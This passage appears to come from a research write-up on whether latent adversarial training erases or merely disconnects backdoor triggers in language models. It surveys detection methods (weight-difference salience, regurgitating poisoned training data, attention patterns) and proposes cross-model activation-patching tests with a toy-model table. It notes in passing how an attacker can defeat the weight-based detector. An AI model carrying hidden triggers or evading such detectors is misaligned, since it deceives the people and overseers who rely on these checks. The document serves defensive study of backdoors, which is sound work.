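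Even when the success rate is low, the trigger may have acquired a new effect. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) discusses this problem in text classifiers. A common repair trains the model to make the attacker's label less likely on triggered inputs. This makes the other labels more likely, so the trigger may start to produce a different wrong answer. After LAT, a language model could similarly start refusing harmless requests that contain the trigger, for example, and a test that counted only harmful answers would miss this.

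Their own method trains the classifier to give the same prediction, and nearly the same internal representation, with and without the trigger. They compare its accuracy on triggered inputs with that of a model retrained on clean data, and by this measure it did better than the strongest alternative in 30 of 45 settings. This is the closest to an explicit erasure objective, but it requires an estimate of the trigger. Its target also differs slightly from a clean model, which still responds to the trigger's words. For example, a retrained Llama 2 classifier was right on only 79% of inputs when the trigger rewrote sentences in a rare grammatical form, compared with 96% when the trigger was a rare word.

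### Traces in weights and leaked text

A trigger can also leave a trace in the weights themselves. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, subtracts a trusted model's weights from the suspect's to get the change Δ*W*. For each token *k* in the vocabulary, Khilar takes the activation *x* that the token normally produces at a given layer of the base model, and calculates

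salience(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*(*k*)‖

which is how strongly the weight change acts on that token. Some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning, so the method compares each score with those from clean fine-tuned models. Suppose one token has a salience of 6, where clean models average 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and another has a salience of 3, where they average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. The second is the suspicious one, at ten standard deviations above normal instead of one.

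In two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium, the top-ranked token was part of the real trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it by penalising the score used to rank tokens while planting the backdoor.

The gradient argument implies that such a trace would probably survive LAT without proxies, at least in the layers before the first perturbation. But LAT also changes the weights in ways unrelated to the backdoor, which could obscure the trace, so the comparison models should be clean models given the same LAT.

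Finding the trace after LAT would not show that the backdoor could still work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its original value, the backdoor still succeeded 97% of the time, so the trace was not what made it work. In one Qwen model, the trace remained after other training had destroyed the backdoor. At most, a trace after LAT would suggest that some layers still process the trigger's tokens unusually, perhaps without affecting any later computation.

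Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) recover triggers by getting a model to repeat its training data. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, they gave sleeper agents only the marker that opens a user's turn and sampled the continuation with 510 different settings. The outputs often closely matched poisoned training examples, including the trigger. LAT trains only the model's answers, not the user messages before them, so it might leave this memory intact. But remembering a poisoned example is different from detecting a trigger in a prompt. The recovery method also assumes the backdoor was learned by supervised fine-tuning, whereas the five competition models learned theirs by reinforcement learning.

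Bullwinkel and colleagues describe an attention pattern that is closer to a trigger encoding. In their sleeper agents, the trigger's tokens attend to one another, but the request tokens that follow attend to the trigger unusually little. They suggest that the model processes the trigger along a partly separate path. One could look for this pattern after LAT. Because the competition's triggers come at the end of the request, and a token can't attend to anything that follows it, the test would have to use the tokens after the trigger, such as those of the answer.

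### A proposed cross-model patching test

Patching between models could test more directly whether LAT erases a backdoor or only disconnects it. Prakash and colleagues used cross-model patching in 2024 to compare fine-tuned models with their base model. The proposal below adapts the idea to LAT, and no published study appears to have tried it on a LAT-treated backdoor.

The tester gives the treated model a harmful request with the trigger and saves the residual stream at some layer. The tester then gives the original backdoored model the same request without the trigger and replaces its activations at that layer with the saved ones. If the original model's later layers now produce a harmful answer, the treated model's activations must still contain a signal that the old link can use, which a probe alone can't show.

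The reverse test checks whether the link between the trigger and the harmful behavior still works. The tester saves the original model's activations on the triggered request and inserts them into the treated model, which again gets the request without the trigger. If the answer is harmful, the treated model's later layers can still produce harmful output from the original model's trigger activations.

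The original toy model has *a* = 4, *w* = 2 and a constant of −5. The forward test uses the treated model's *a* with the original's *w* and constant, and the reverse test uses the original's *a* with the treated model's *w* and constant.

| Treated model | Harm with trigger | Treated state in original model | Original state in treated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erased (*a* = 0) | 0.7% | 0.7% | 95% |
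| Disconnected (*w* = 0) | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% |
| Both parts removed | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| Both parts halved | 4.7% | 27% | 27% |
| Constant lowered to −13 | 0.7% | 95% | 0.7% |

The models in the first three rows behave identically when the trigger is present, but the two tests together distinguish them. The tests do not distinguish a cut link from a lowered constant, though the model still encodes the trigger in both cases.

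Results can be expressed as recovery on a scale between the original model's logits with and without the trigger. In the row with both parts halved, either patch raises the logit from −5 to −1. This is a recovery of 50%, which matches the fraction of each part that remains.

In Gaperon-8B, restoring the activations at all of the trigger's positions brought back nearly the whole effect even at the first layer, because the model could then detect the trigger from its tokens. The tester should therefore copy only the positions after the trigger, such as the formatting tokens that end the user's turn. Even these may carry some information about the trigger's spelling, so the tester should repeat the forward test with activations from a clean model. Only recovery beyond what the clean model's activations produce counts as evidence of a surviving encoding. The reverse test also needs a clean model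 as a control, because the link that the backdoor uses may already exist there.

Repeating the forward test at every layer would show where the encoding weakens. In the two-stage toy model, LAT reduced both *a*₂ and *w* from 2 to about 0.7 but did not change the first stage. Copying the treated model's first-stage signal into the original model gives a 95% chance of harm. The chance is only 10% when the second-stage signal is copied, because LAT has reduced that signal from 4 to 1.4.

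All of this assumes that a given direction in the residual stream represents the same thing in both models. This is plausible because the treated model started from the original's weights, but LAT may have rotated some directions. Rotation would weaken the signal, as it does for a reused probe. A 60-degree rotation would lower the forward test's result in the disconnected toy model from 95% to 27%.

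A constant shift could also mislead the tester. If LAT lowered every state by 4, the trigger would still raise *h* by 4, but only from −4 to 0, and copying that 0 into the original model would produce no harm. The tester can correct for this by subtracting the treated model's activations without the trigger from those with it, then adding the difference to the original model's untriggered activations.

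Rotation is harder to correct. The tester could fit a linear map between the two models' activations on ordinary prompts, but those activations may hardly vary along the trigger's direction, which would make the map unreliable for that direction. The "CalatheaOrnata" model can serve as a check because its trigger still worked after DPO without LAT. If activations from that DPO-trained version failed to restore harmful behavior in the original, the same failure after LAT would be weak evidence of erasure.

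Transplanted activations can also produce harmful answers by disrupting the original model's refusal, without reviving the backdoor. To check for this, the tester should transplant random vectors of the same length, and activations from the treated model on requests that end in a random string instead of the trigger. If these controls produce harmful answers as often as the real trigger's activations do, the transplant has only disrupted refusal.
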